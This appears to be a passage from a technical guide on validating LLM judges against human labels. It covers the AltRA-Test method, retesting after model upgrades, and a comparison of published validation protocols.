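The alt-test also needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their method repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, then replaces one label per item with the judge's. It compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The judge passes if

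alpha with the judge − alpha with people only + 0.1 × (1 − alpha with people only)

is above zero in at least about 95% of the draws. If the people's alpha is 0.6, the judge may lower it by up to 0.04.

In simulations with 100 items, judges that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. With 200 items, the more accurate judges passed 98% of the time. A pass on 100 items is therefore good evidence, but a failure may only mean there were too few items. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the people's alpha is below 0.2. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and when alpha fell below 0.1, even a judge that answered at random began to pass.

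One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% when each judge used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best. The 47% is somewhat generous because the best method was chosen after the results were known. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing for 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. Results varied greatly by task, as every judge passed for restaurant reviews and none passed for persuasion.

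One image dataset had independent correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test replaces one of three human labels with the judge's. A team that plans to replace all three with a single judge would rely on it more heavily, because no people would remain to outvote its mistakes.

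### Recording settings and retesting

Once a team has chosen a judge, it should record everything needed to run it again:

- the full model version, the host and any gateway
- the reasoning setting, the output limit and any sampling settings
- the complete prompt and rubric, and how the software orders the answers
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them
- the code that reads verdicts, and what it does when one is missing

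It is also worth saving the raw responses, since they allow someone to correct a fault in the code without paying for new verdicts.

A judge needs retesting after every model upgrade, even though some upgrades might change very little. After a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day, and staff had to investigate whether the product had become worse. They could have found out quickly by running the evaluator on a fixed set of texts, because a large change in the verdicts on those texts has to come from the judge.

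The rerun rate shows how many verdicts to expect to change on a retest. If a judge normally changes 3% of its verdicts, about 6 of 200 fixed items will change, and there is only about a 2% chance that 12 or more will. A retest makes sense after any change to the recorded settings, and on a regular schedule because providers don't always announce updates.

The judge's error rates may change when the chatbot under evaluation changes. Fixed items can't reveal this, so the team needs new labels on the new chatbot's responses.

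### How this compares with other published advice

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol", which is a minimum set of checks before using a judge:

1. Report a chance-corrected figure, such as Cohen's kappa, as the main measure of agreement.
2. Show the answers in both orders and report position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, without caching.
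4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If self-agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports three recommendations that Google published in October 2026. Teams should score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. They should measure how well the judge agrees with human experts, correcting for chance agreement. They should also use several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or running at least two models on the same output.

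| | Norman and colleagues | Google, as Lagonsin reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected comparison with people | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated runs | Yes | Yes |
| Swapped answers | Yes | Mentions the bias, but no test |
| Reworded instructions | No | No |
| Several judges | No | Yes |
| Costs of different errors | No | No |
| Checks after deployment | No | Watches for models drifting apart |

Both are useful, but they wouldn't be enough to choose a judge for the screening example, because neither separates missed failures from false flags. Kappa combines these errors into one number, so two judges with the same kappa could suit very different purposes.

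The 0.10 limit on position bias is too lenient. If ties aren't allowed, a judge just under the limit changes its verdict on nearly 20% of pairs, and possibly more, when the two answers swap places. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs where this happens, is a better test. Many current models don't accept a temperature of zero, so teams should rerun the judge at the settings they will use.

Google treats large swings in a judge's scores as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. Scores can also swing because an answer falls between two grades, and rewriting the rubric may not help with that. Google also suggests using agreement between models to spot declining quality without immediate human review. A sudden rise in disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but steady agreement is weaker evidence that quality hasn't declined.
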